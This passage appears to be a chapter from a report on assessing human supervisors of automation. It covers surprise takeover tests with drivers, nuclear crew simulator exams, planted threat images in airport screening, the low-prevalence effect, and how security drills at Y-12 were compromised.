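An operator who answers every question about the situation correctly may still fail to act when something goes wrong. The most direct way to test whether she will act is to stage a problem without warning her and watch what she does. Researchers have done this mostly with drivers, in simulators and on closed tracks, and have found that a driver can hit an obstacle while looking straight at it with both hands on the wheel.

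### How a surprise test works

The assessor first lets the automation run well for long enough that the operator gets used to supervising it. Then comes an event that the automation can't handle and that nobody has told the operator to expect. The assessor times each stage of the response separately:

| Stage | In a car | In the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | The driver leans forward or stares at something ahead | The operator stops what she is doing and opens the valve's trend display |
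| Hands on the control | She touches the wheel | She opens the control panel for the reactor feed |
| First action | She steers or brakes | She cuts the feed |
| Outcome | The car misses the obstacle | The temperature stays within limits |

A single time for the whole response wouldn't show which part of it went wrong. An operator who is slow to show surprise probably wasn't watching. One who shows surprise early but acts late may not know what to do, or may expect the automation to handle the problem. If the operator acts promptly and the outcome is still bad, they may lack skill, or the event may have left them too little time.

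Surprise is the least certain of the four measures because someone has to judge from a video when a person's face or posture changed. The other three are easier to record, but only the last shows whether the takeover worked.

### Crashing with eyes on the object

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments of this kind on a test track, with 106 drivers in all. The crash figures come from the second and third, which together had 76 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes these two in detail and analyses the drivers' responses stage by stage.

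Each driver supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo seemed to drive itself almost perfectly, partly because the researchers used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden or unobtrusive person does some of the automation's work. Before the drive, the researchers explained that the system had limits and that drivers must intervene when needed, giving objects in the lane as an example. If a driver looked away for too long or too often, an experimenter in the back seat triggered a reminder on the instrument display.

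At the end of the half hour, a stationary object lay in the lane. For some drivers it was a garbage bag and for others an inflatable car. It came into view in stages:

- About 11 seconds before the car would reach it, the driver could see the object for the first time from the top of a crest, 206 metres away.
- At about 8 seconds, the car in front hid it again.
- At 3.5 seconds, the car in front began to swerve out of the lane.
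- At 2.5 seconds, the object was fully visible.

The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. With this sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. As designed, the reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where the researchers required it, their hands on the wheel. All but one of the drivers looked at the road throughout the last two seconds. Yet about a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

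Victor and colleagues concluded that engagement is partly cognitive, since a driver has to both see the threat and understand that she needs to act. A driver monitoring system that checked only gaze would have rated nearly all of these drivers as attentive at the moment of the crash.

Holding the wheel didn't noticeably help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to (26%). At least seven of the nine were already holding the wheel 13.5 seconds before impact. In the third experiment, which split 60 drivers evenly between the two conditions, the drivers who had to hold the wheel steered no earlier than the others.

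These numbers are too small to prove that the requirement has no effect. They are consistent with it lowering the crash rate by about 17 percentage points or raising it by about 25. They do show that keeping hands on the wheel is not enough. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that the result may apply only to obstacles ahead. If a car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver who is holding the wheel may correct it by reflex.

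### Were the drivers waiting for the car to act?

The researchers think these drivers crashed because they expected the car to avoid the object. After the event, each driver rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the automation to handle it.

| Reported trust | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

The timing fits this explanation well. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same point, a median of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust drivers steered 1.9 seconds before reaching it, about 37 metres away, while the high-trust drivers steered only 1.1 seconds before, about 21 metres away. The two groups therefore differed mainly in how long they waited after noticing that something was wrong. When asked afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to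 act.

Drivers gave these ratings after the event, so the outcome may have distorted them. Someone who has just driven into an inflatable car could easily explain the crash by saying they expected their own car to stop. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not as evidence of cause.

Trust also can't fully explain who crashed, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Attention seems to explain some of the difference. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) studied the full half hour for 54 of the drivers. Crashing was associated with looking at the road less, keeping the gaze concentrated on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to reminders. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the drive. An algorithm that combined all three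 habits identified the drivers who crashed very accurately, but it still needs testing on new drivers and other kinds of event.

Trust and inattention are hard to separate because a driver who trusts the car has less reason to watch the road. A driver may also have trusted the people in the back seat to keep her from harm. Indifference to hitting a bag looks like an unlikely explanation, since almost the same share of drivers hit the inflatable car (8 of 30) as hit the bag (13 of 46).

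In another experiment, the right response was to let the car avoid the obstacle. *Do you trust me?* (2023) put 36 people in a Ford that drove them on public roads for about two hours, while a person again stood in for the automation, secretly or openly. For most of the route, the Ford simulated conditional automation, in which drivers may stop watching the road until the car asks them to take over. Then, on a test track, the Ford approached a cardboard box in its lane and braked or swerved to avoid it. Of the 34 people with usable video, only two intervened.

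The drivers in that study who did nothing behaved much like some of the drivers who crashed in Sweden, but they were right about what the car would do. High trust is a problem only when it exceeds what the system can handle. Assessors therefore learn little from a trust rating unless they also ask which situations the operator expects the automation to handle.

### Telling drivers what to expect

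If false expectations caused the crashes, changing what drivers expect should change how they respond. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin tested this with 96 drivers at Virginia Tech in a study for NHTSA, *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (2021). Half the drivers heard that the car would keep itself centred in the lane and that they "may need to intervene in rare circumstances". The others heard that it gave only slight steering help and that they would probably need to intervene. The researchers also varied how well the steering worked, so for half the drivers the car steered better or worse than described.

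Everyone drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then at 40 miles per hour on a test track, where they sometimes watched videos or answered text messages. On the seventh run, without warning, either their car drifted out of its lane, or the car two places ahead braked sharply and the one in between swerved away.

Drivers who had heard the more confident description had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, both on the public road and just before the unexpected event. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no effect to about nine times the odds. Neither the description nor the car's real steering ability significantly affected how long the event took to resolve. In 13 cases, the driver had not reacted after six seconds, so the experimenter stepped in.

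This is a better test of cause than asking people about their trust afterwards, because the researchers decided what each driver heard. But it doesn't refute the explanation for the Swedish crashes, because the descriptions differed mainly in what they said about steering, and the slow car called for braking. The cruise control could also slow to match the car ahead without the driver's help, so the measured time sometimes reflected the car's response instead of the driver's.

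Some drivers in every group did not brake for the slow car even though they were watching it. They told the researchers they wanted to "see what the car would do". This gives some independent support to the explanation that drivers were waiting for the car to act, because the study involved a different car, country and research team. Here, too, waiting was not clearly a mistake, since the drivers' own car could slow down by itself.

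After a single surprise, the drivers spent less time with their hands off the wheel, and when they had a video to watch, the share of time they looked away from the road fell by 8 percentage points. The surprise had this effect even though they knew no more were planned. Their trust ratings did not change significantly, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

### Takeovers with and without an alarm

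In all of these events, the driver had to notice the problem herself. Much of the research on takeover instead measures how quickly drivers respond to a takeover request, which is an alarm telling them to resume control. That task is very different, because the alarm alerts the driver to the problem and removes any doubt about whether the car will handle it.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of this research, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Only 34 of the conditions had no takeover request, so the overall average mostly describes drivers who responded to an alarm. It would be a poor basis for a safety case about partial automation that may give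 no warning of an obstacle, as in the BlueCruise crashes.

In experiments that directly compared driving with and without a takeover request, drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with one. The average across all studies was slower with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), but studies with a request also tended to use more advanced automation, give drivers more time and let them do other things.

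Without an alarm, it is also unclear when to start measuring takeover time. In the Swedish experiments, the low-trust drivers steered at a median of 1.9 seconds before reaching the object. Their takeover time was about 0.6 seconds if measured from when the object was fully visible, but about 9 seconds if measured from when it first appeared over the crest. Reporting the time left before impact avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on when the driver could first have noticed the object.

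In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator experiment, drivers using hands-off partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers when a hazard developed, and with less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers had started to respond before the hazard fully developed.

Average takeover times also leave out the worst cases. Suppose ten drivers have six seconds to respond, and nine take over after 2.5 seconds while the tenth never does. Studies usually drop the driver who didn't respond, so the published average would be 2.5 seconds even though one driver in ten would have crashed. Among those who respond, a minority take much longer than the average. An assessor should ask for the share of people who failed to take over in time, the slowest times and the mean.

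### Why a fast response can be a bad one

Researchers disagree about what counts as taking over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found two common definitions. Some studies measure the time until the driver is physically ready, for example when her hands reach the wheel. Others measure the time until her first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

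Liang and colleagues prefer the second, partly because the time people take to get physically ready varies little between scenarios. This physical response seems to be largely a reflex. If drivers grab the wheel about equally fast in easy and difficult situations, an assessor can learn little from their speed about whether they have understood the situation.

The second definition has a similar weakness, since a driver can turn the wheel 2 degrees in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers who had little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, with harsh braking or steering. A driver who checks the mirror and steers after three seconds may avoid a car in the next lane that one who swerves after one second would hit. Drivers who had more time generally took longer to respond, probably because they looked around and adjusted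 their position first.

The same thing can happen in the control room. When the operator finally notices the cooling valve, she might switch its controller to manual within ten seconds, which would look like an excellent takeover time. But the valve would then stay at 92% while the heat exchanger went on clogging, and the temperature would start to rise sooner than if she had left the controller alone. A colleague who spent two minutes comparing the valve position with the temperature and then cut the feed would get a much better result, despite taking over much more slowly.

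Takeover quality therefore needs its own measures. For drivers, Zhang and colleagues suggest recording the shortest time to collision and how hard the car braked or turned. For the plant, the assessor could record the highest temperature reached and whether the operator's actions caused any new problems. Pipkorn and colleagues recorded whether drivers avoided the object but not how well they steered, so some of the 55 who avoided it may have done so in a way that would have been dangerous in traffic.

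A test should also include some events in which taking over would be wrong. If every surprise requires action, an operator who grabs the controls whenever anything unusual happens will get a perfect score. Because each person can have only one true surprise, an assessor could give half the group an event that the automation can't handle and the other half a similar-looking one that it can, then compare how often each half intervenes.

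### One surprise per person

Surprise makes these tests hard to game, but it is lost after the first event. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took over about one second faster the second time than the first. Since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, many published times come from drivers who were expecting another event. People who have taken the test can also tell their colleagues about it. If every annual simulator session at a plant includes a failure, operators will arrive expecting one even if they don't know what it will be.

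One event per person is enough to evaluate a system or a training course, because the assessor can pool many people's results. It is much weaker evidence about an individual. An operator who would handle only half of these events has an even chance of passing a single test, and one who would handle 90% has a one-in-ten chance of failing. Repeated drills at work can give a better estimate, but those operators know that drills happen and may be expecting one.

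Volunteers also know that researchers are observing them, which probably makes them perform better than they would in everyday driving. In the Swedish experiments, a test leader sat behind the driver and asked for ratings during the drive, and there was no other traffic. A safety driver in the back seat and a soft obstacle could make drivers perform worse, because they may sense that nothing terrible will happen. These experiments don't show which effect is larger, so the 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a real road.

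Simulators make the danger even less real, and nearly all of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used one. Only five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may correctly show the direction of an effect, such as whether an alarm helps, even when the measured takeover times are wrong. An assessor can therefore rely on simulator results more when choosing between two alarm designs than when deciding whether three seconds is enough warning.

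The last difficulty is that half an hour is a short time to get used to automation. Mueller and colleagues found that drivers' attention declined over four weeks with Autopilot, so a driver who has commuted with such a system for six months may be less ready to take over than someone who first used it that morning. But she may also have seen it fail several times and so know its limits better. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often the system fails, since she has few chances to learn its limits if it almost never does. To find out, an assessor would have to stage the surprise for people who already use the automation every day, during what seems to them an ordinary journey or shift.

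## Drills and planted faults in working facilities

A surprise on a test track works only once per driver, but some facilities test the same operators repeatedly as part of their normal work. At one European airport, software inserts an image of a weapon, bomb or other prohibited item into the X-ray images of passengers' bags about 800 times a day. US nuclear power plants put control-room crews through simulated accidents every year. These tests are closer to the real job than any proxy, but they can be expensive, they change the behaviour they measure, and the people who take them often have a strong interest in the result.

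### Simulator examinations of nuclear crews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires everyone who holds a licence to operate a reactor to pass an operating test each year and a written examination every two years. The plant writes, runs and grades these tests itself, and NRC inspectors check its work. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), the procedure those inspectors follow, describes what the operating test should involve:

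1. The plant's staff write scenarios for a crew. Each scenario has at least five malfunctions, including one that comes after the crew has started its emergency procedures. It also has at least one major upset and two critical tasks, which are actions the crew must get right to keep the plant safe.
2. Different crews take the test in different weeks, so the staff vary it. Fewer than half of the events may repeat ones from earlier weeks.
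3. The crew works through the scenarios in a control-room simulator. Each operator takes part in at least two.
4. Each operator also performs at least five separate tasks while an evaluator watches. In at least 40% of them, the usual method fails and the operator has to find another.
5. The evaluators compare what people did with written standards and decide who passed. Anyone who fails gets more training and a new test, with events that call for different actions.
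6. Every two years, NRC inspectors watch part of a test and check whether they agree with the plant's decisions.

If more than 20% of a plant's operators or crews fail their tests, the NRC treats the result as a deficiency in the plant's performance. Under separate NRC guidance, a high failure rate can lead to a formal finding even if nobody has made a serious mistake on shift, because it makes such a mistake more likely. This encourages plants to train their operators well, but it also gives them a reason to write easy tests. The minimum number of malfunctions and the inspectors' second opinion on grading guard against that.

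A crew that passes the test has shown it can diagnose faults and take over when it expects trouble. NRC inspectors also watch crews in the real control room, at least four times a year at most sites, but under the procedure they are supposed to choose periods of heightened activity or risk, such as startups and shutdowns. That is sensible, because mistakes probably do the most harm then, but it means neither the test nor the visits cover a quiet night like the one when our chemical-plant operator lost track of her cooling valve.

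### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airport screeners have the opposite problem from a nuclear crew in a simulator, because they may look at bags for years without seeing a bomb. Threat image projection is a way of testing them on the job. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked at the European airport mentioned above:

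1. The airport keeps a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of prohibited items for each of its two types of machine. Most of them show bombs.
2. The software picks 2.9% of bags, or about one in 35, and adds an item to the X-ray image at a random position.
3. If the screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and the system immediately tells her whether it had planted one.
4. If it had, she examines the bag's image again without the planted item. If it had not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.
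5. The system records each planted item as a hit or a miss, and the airport typically reviews the hit rates every six months.

The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners between 2015 and 2019. The average hit rate was below 90% for the first two and a half years and rose over the whole period. To check whether the hit rates reflected how well screeners detect real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught the items in 79% of these tests.

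Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests. A rise of one standard deviation in a screener's hit rate was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item, the equivalent of catching roughly 85% instead of 79%. The scores therefore help distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones, but an airport whose screeners catch 90% of planted images should not expect them to catch 90% of real threats.

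The gap between the two rates depends partly on how hard each test is. In the covert tests, the odds of catching an item in the most difficult category were about an eighth of those in the easiest, so the airport could have raised or lowered its 79% rate substantially by choosing different items. The choice of faults can affect the hit rate at any facility that plants them, so a safety case that quotes a hit rate should explain who chose the faults and how.

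A screener's score must also be based on many events to be reliable. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. The usual minimum of 0.7 is enough for a rough comparison, but reliability should be at least 0.8 when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining.

| Reliability | Planted images needed per screener, first half-year | Planted images needed per screener, last half-year |
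|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers roughly doubled because nearly everyone was scoring well by the end, which left little difference between screeners to measure. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few planted images for a reliability of 0.8. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether scores rose because screeners had become more skilled or because they had come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its image library each year, and the average screener saw 345 planted images every six months. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

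The airport's data also lacked a false-alarm rate. The system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. A high hit rate could therefore partly reflect a habit of rejecting more bags.

### Why people miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment on this prevalence effect, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Better automation makes faults rarer, so the people supervising it may miss a larger share of them.

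One explanation is that people become more reluctant to say they have found something. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items (d′) did not change consistently. A higher threshold can by itself cause many more misses. The careful reviewer in the opening section caught 75% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of sound decisions. If she raised her threshold until she flagged only 1% of sound decisions, with the same d′, she would catch about 50% of errors.

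The average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Still, the direction of the effect was very consistent. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices, so an assessor should not assume that experience protects operators.

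Another explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. This is a single online experiment, and it depends on people reporting their own thoughts correctly.

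How well missed faults measure engagement depends on which explanation is right. If Dewis and colleagues are right, an operator who misses a rare fault was usually not following the task, and more reminders to pay attention would help. Under the threshold explanation, an operator can look carefully at a rare fault, half recognise it and still let it pass, so more reminders would do little.

### What planted faults do to vigilance

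Planting faults makes them less rare, which should make operators better at finding them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted targets and 75.6% with planted targets scattered among the real displays. False alarms did not increase significantly.

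The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, people had to look for both a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding real Ts but no better at finding real Os. Eye tracking showed that people looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted more often, which may explain the difference. A facility that always plants the same kind of fault may therefore train its operators to look for that kind, and learn nothing about how well they find other kinds. This applies both to bombs in suitcases and to the defects that researchers seed in AI-written code.

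These experiments used many more planted targets than a workplace could. In the experiment with the 7.6-point gain, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%, while the airport planted an item in 2.9% of bags. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with airports that did not, so lower planting rates may also help. A second checker is an alternative to planting. In breast screening, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

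Planting faults changes operators' vigilance, so the hit rate describes operators who are used to meeting planted faults. A screener who looks at 10,000 bags at this airport will see about 290 planted threats and perhaps no real bomb. If the airport stopped planting images, threats would become far rarer and she would probably miss more of them. Similarly, if a company plants errors in its reviewers' work for only one month a year, the hit rate from that month is too optimistic for the other eleven. Planting errors at a similar rate all year would avoid this.

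Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect in studies that told people after every display whether they were right, probably because this kept confirming how rare targets were. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only after planted targets, and people who got it found more targets overall. The two results are compatible if detection depends on how common people believe targets to be. They suggest that a facility should tell operators about the planted faults they caught or missed, but not confirm every harmless case.

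### When a real event looks like a test

Operators who face frequent tests may mistake a real event for another test. Suppose a chemical plant holds four unannounced drills a year and has one real upset every five years. Over five years, 20 of the 21 events are drills, so an operator who assumes every event is a drill will be right 95% of the time. With a drill every month, she will be right 98% of the time, so the extra drills that keep her alert also give her more reason to doubt that an event is real.

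The best protection is to make the right response the same for real and planted faults and to reveal the test only after the operator has responded. Threat image projection does this, because the screener learns that an item was fake only by reporting it. If the system then displays a message that it planted no image, whatever she saw is really in the bag. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may take that message to mean that the bag is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, partly so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

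Mistaking a planted fault for a real one can also be dangerous. If an assessor planted a false valve reading in a live control room, the operator might cut the feed to a healthy reactor. Planted faults suit work that can wait for a second look, such as screening bags or reviewing documents and proposed changes to a program. Testing the operator of a continuous process usually requires a simulator. Exercises with armed guards need a signal, known to everyone, that stops the exercise if a real emergency begins.

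### How many drills it takes

Passing a few drills says little about how often an operator or crew would fail. If the true failure rate is *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving for *p* gives

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

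One live exercise for guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee cost between $50,000 and $85,000, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). The complex makes nuclear weapon components and stores enriched uranium.

| Drills, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Cost at the Y-12 price |
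|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| 10 | 26% | $500,000 to $850,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $1.5 million to $2.6 million |
| 59 | 5% | $3.0 million to $5.0 million |
| 299 | 1% | $15 million to $25 million |

A single failure in 30 drills raises the bound from 9.5% to about 15%, and lowering it to 5% takes 93 drills in total with no second failure.

The formula also assumes that the drills are independent, which is often false. Running several scenarios in one exercise makes each one cheaper. But if the same guards defend against four attacks on the same day, anything that helps them in one, such as a good commander or a leaked plan, probably helps them in all four. The four results may then provide little more evidence than a single result would.

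The main advantage of planted images is that they are far cheaper than live exercises. The average screener at the European airport faced 345 of them every six months. A screener who caught them all could claim a miss rate below 0.9% for images of that kind. That claim would cover only her reading of X-rays, though, whereas a live exercise tests detection, communication and response together. A facility that can afford only a few live exercises can use them to check cheaper methods. Y-12 did this by running most of its attack scenarios on a computer and staging a selection of them with real guards.

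### Y-12 in 2003: winning scenarios they should have lost

On 26 June 2003, Y-12's guards defended the site against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The manager of the government's site office became suspicious and asked the Energy Department's Inspector General for help.

The inspectors confirmed that two guards who took part had seen the computer simulations of all four scenarios the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others to do. But the inspectors watched the simulations and found that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them.

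The exercise was supposed to show whether the simulations were too pessimistic, but it couldn't do that once two of the guards had seen the scenarios. The guards may have won because of what those two had seen, or because the simulations were in fact too pessimistic.

The evidence that earlier tests were also compromised comes from the inspectors' interviews with more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors from Y-12 and neighbouring sites. Several said that managers had been passing on secret details of tests since the mid-1980s, such as which building and wall the attackers would target and whether they would stage a diversion. Others said that managers had replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones, or kept six or seven extra armed guards ready to join in. Some said that guards had tampered with the laser equipment that registers simulated gunshots so that they could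 keep fighting after being hit.

The inspectors found no documents to support or refute these accounts, and the witnesses knew of none, but the inspectors considered the accounts "credible and compelling". Witnesses had named two employees of Wackenhut, the company that had guarded the site since 2000. Both denied ever passing on secret details and said that training focused on the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, so a guard could mistake ordinary preparation for a leak.

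That reasonably explains why the guards practised at the right building, but not how they could have known the exact number of attackers. According to the testimony, they learned that number about three weeks before an exercise in late 2000 or early 2001. The company's own people also supported parts of the account. A Wackenhut official had acknowledged that past tests used stand-by guards. One of the two accused employees said he knew of equipment tampering years earlier, and that corrective action followed after someone was caught doing it.

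### Y-12 in 2012: the test in the patrol car

After intruders breached Y-12's security in July 2012, the Energy Department sent a team to test the guards' knowledge and skills. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, a team member found a copy of the next day's knowledge test in the patrol car of the guard official who was escorting him.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how the test reached the guards. The department's inspection office had sent it by encrypted email to "trusted agents", people with permission to see it in advance, and asked them to check it for accuracy. Some worked for B&W, the company that ran the site. B&W forwarded the test to a manager at the guard company, WSI-Oak Ridge, who was not a trusted agent. By the next day, a WSI officer was emailing the test, including the answers, to shift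 captains as a study aid. At least two captains passed it on, and a lieutenant made copies for the guards.

The emails show that the test leaked, but not why. The guard company's staff all testified that nobody had meant to cheat. The inspectors had no direct evidence of intent, but they doubted the denials, and they did not believe the supervisors who said they hadn't noticed the heading that identified the document as a test.

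The inspectors also had an email in which the officer who circulated the questions wrote that it would not be a good idea for a guard to "have these in hand during an audit". The guard company later gave B&W two versions of this email, one without those words. The officer said he had considered altering the email, decided against it and then printed the altered version by mistake. He said his warning had meant only that the questions were for the guard force. The inspectors couldn't determine whether this was true, and the company dismissed him because it believed he had been less than truthful.

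No guard got a false score from the leaked test, because the team rewrote it. The inspectors put this down to luck.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for Y-12, blamed a contractor official for abusing the trusted-agent system. The inspectors agreed that the contractor was at fault, but they saw a deeper cause in the fact that a contractor was left to review a test of its own performance, because the federal security official at the site had said that commenting on the test was not his role. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, B&W later asked for a clarification because it was concerned that readers might think one of its managers routinely gave tests to guards. The manager had described sending the tests to the guards' management for checking.

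### An examiner who passed guards on tests they had not taken

Examiners can also make test results unreliable. In 2011 and 2012, the small unit that protects the US Energy Secretary scored well on tests of its response times and tactics. But the department's Inspector General found that examiners had told the unit about tests in advance and drilled its members on the answers, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative news organisation. He also found that an evaluator had reported passes on sections that members had failed or never taken.

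The Inspector General could not establish the evaluator's reasons. The evaluator said that the agents "were not coached but were provided guidance". The agents did not know the evacuation plans or fully understand the alarm system. The Inspector General concluded that the department did not know how well the unit could respond to an emergency. The department promised a new evaluation system with tests twice a year, but maintained that its protection work was not at risk.

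### What compromised the tests, and what might prevent it

Advance notice did the most obvious damage to these tests. After the 2012 leak, the department's inspection office began using emails that recipients could not forward, and in at least one case it checked a test in person. The inspectors also wanted clear rules about when to use trusted agents and how to mark test material. The NRC goes further, expecting plants to keep crews who have finished a test away from those still waiting, control access to the simulator, and ensure that nobody faces test items they helped to write or check. At Y-12 in 2003, according to testimony, word of the remaining targets spread among the guards after the first of the four scenarios.

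The NRC considers a test compromised if any activity affected its fairness, or would have affected it if nobody had noticed, "regardless of intent". Under this definition, the 2012 test was compromised even if nobody meant to cheat. An assessor who adopts it can throw out a result without proving that somebody lied.

When managers choose the participants, a drill can end up testing the best people available instead of the ordinary shift. Wackenhut addressed this by recording where all the guards were at a particular moment and starting the exercise with them in those positions. A control room or review team could do something similar by drawing names from the normal rota just before the test.

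It is harder to separate the people who plan a test from those who take it. Wackenhut helped to plan the exercises that its own guards took part in, and part of its fee depended on its performance. The Inspector General recommended reconsidering this arrangement, adding barriers between planners and participants, and taking the findings into account when setting the fee. But outsiders may not know a site well enough to write a realistic test. Officials told the inspectors in 2012 that federal staff at many sites lacked the knowledge to review one. Nuclear power plants also write and grade their own tests. The NRC accepts this because its inspectors observe some of the tests and it can run the examination itself if it loses confidence in a plant.

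Records help only if somebody checks them. In 2000, Y-12 bought new laser equipment that stored enough data to reveal some kinds of tampering, but nobody used the data to reconstruct either of the two tests that the inspectors reviewed. A 2005 inspection of guard training at the same complex found that people had signed attendance sheets for training they had not received.

The 2003 leak came to light because someone had predicted the result beforehand. Any facility can do the same with little effort by writing down, before each drill, how well it expects the operators to do and why. Managers will want to know the reason for a much worse result anyway, but they should question a much better one just as closely.

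## Studies that measured several signals at once

An assessor who has only proxies to go on between drills needs to know which one agrees best with detection. Comparing separate studies is a poor way to find out. If gaze correlates with performance at 0.5 among drivers and probe scores correlate with it at 0.3 among control-room operators, gaze may be the better proxy, or driving may be an easier job to measure. When researchers record both signals from the same people during the same events, differences between jobs or people can't explain the gap. They can also see where the signals disagree, such as when an operator looks busy, feels confident and misses the fault.

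An experiment that records several signals can still compare them unfairly if the researchers use a good version of one and a poor version of another. This problem affects two such experiments, which came to nearly opposite results about gaze.

### Six dials and a blank screen

De Winter and colleagues used an experiment with 86 engineering students to argue for eye movements over freeze probes. The students watched six dials on a screen, each with a randomly moving pointer and a dashed threshold line, and pressed the space bar whenever any pointer crossed its line. They watched seven 90-second videos, each with 74 to 115 crossings. After each video the screen went blank, and they marked on paper where the six pointers had been.

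The researchers calculated three scores for each person:

- **Detection** was the share of crossings for which the person pressed the space bar within half a second before or after the crossing.
- **Visual sampling** was the share of crossings for which the person's gaze rested on a square around the right dial (420 pixels wide) during that same one-second window.
- **The freeze-probe score** was the share of the 42 pointers that the person drew on the correct side of the threshold.

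For example, if a pointer crosses its line 30 seconds into the video, a look at that dial at 29.7 seconds counts towards visual sampling, but a long look that ends at 29 seconds doesn't.

Visual sampling correlated with detection at 0.78 across individuals, so it accounted for about 61% of the variance in detection. The freeze-probe score correlated with detection at only 0.20, which could be chance in a group of this size.

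The counts for single crossings are less impressive:

| | Looked at the dial | Did not look at the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the space bar | 20,839 (61%) | 5,208 (28%) |
| Did not press | 13,445 (39%) | 13,135 (72%) |

The correlation here is 0.31. It rises to 0.78 across individuals because averaging each person's scores over roughly 600 crossings cancels out most of the chance variation. An assessor could therefore use ten minutes of such data to rank people, but not to tell whether someone had noticed a particular crossing.

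In about half of the missed crossings, the person had looked at the dial within the window. Some of those looks came just after the crossing, perhaps too late for a press to count. The 28% in the other column is also hard to interpret. People can see a pointer move in their peripheral vision, but crossings also came about once per second and all six dials shared one key, so a press meant for one dial could count for another.

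The visual-sampling score is also closer to performance than a proxy should be. It is measured in the same second as the key press, and a person about to press will usually be looking at the dial. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the score has not yet been shown to predict later performance, which is what an assessor needs it to do.

### Whether the memory test was a fair version of SAGAT

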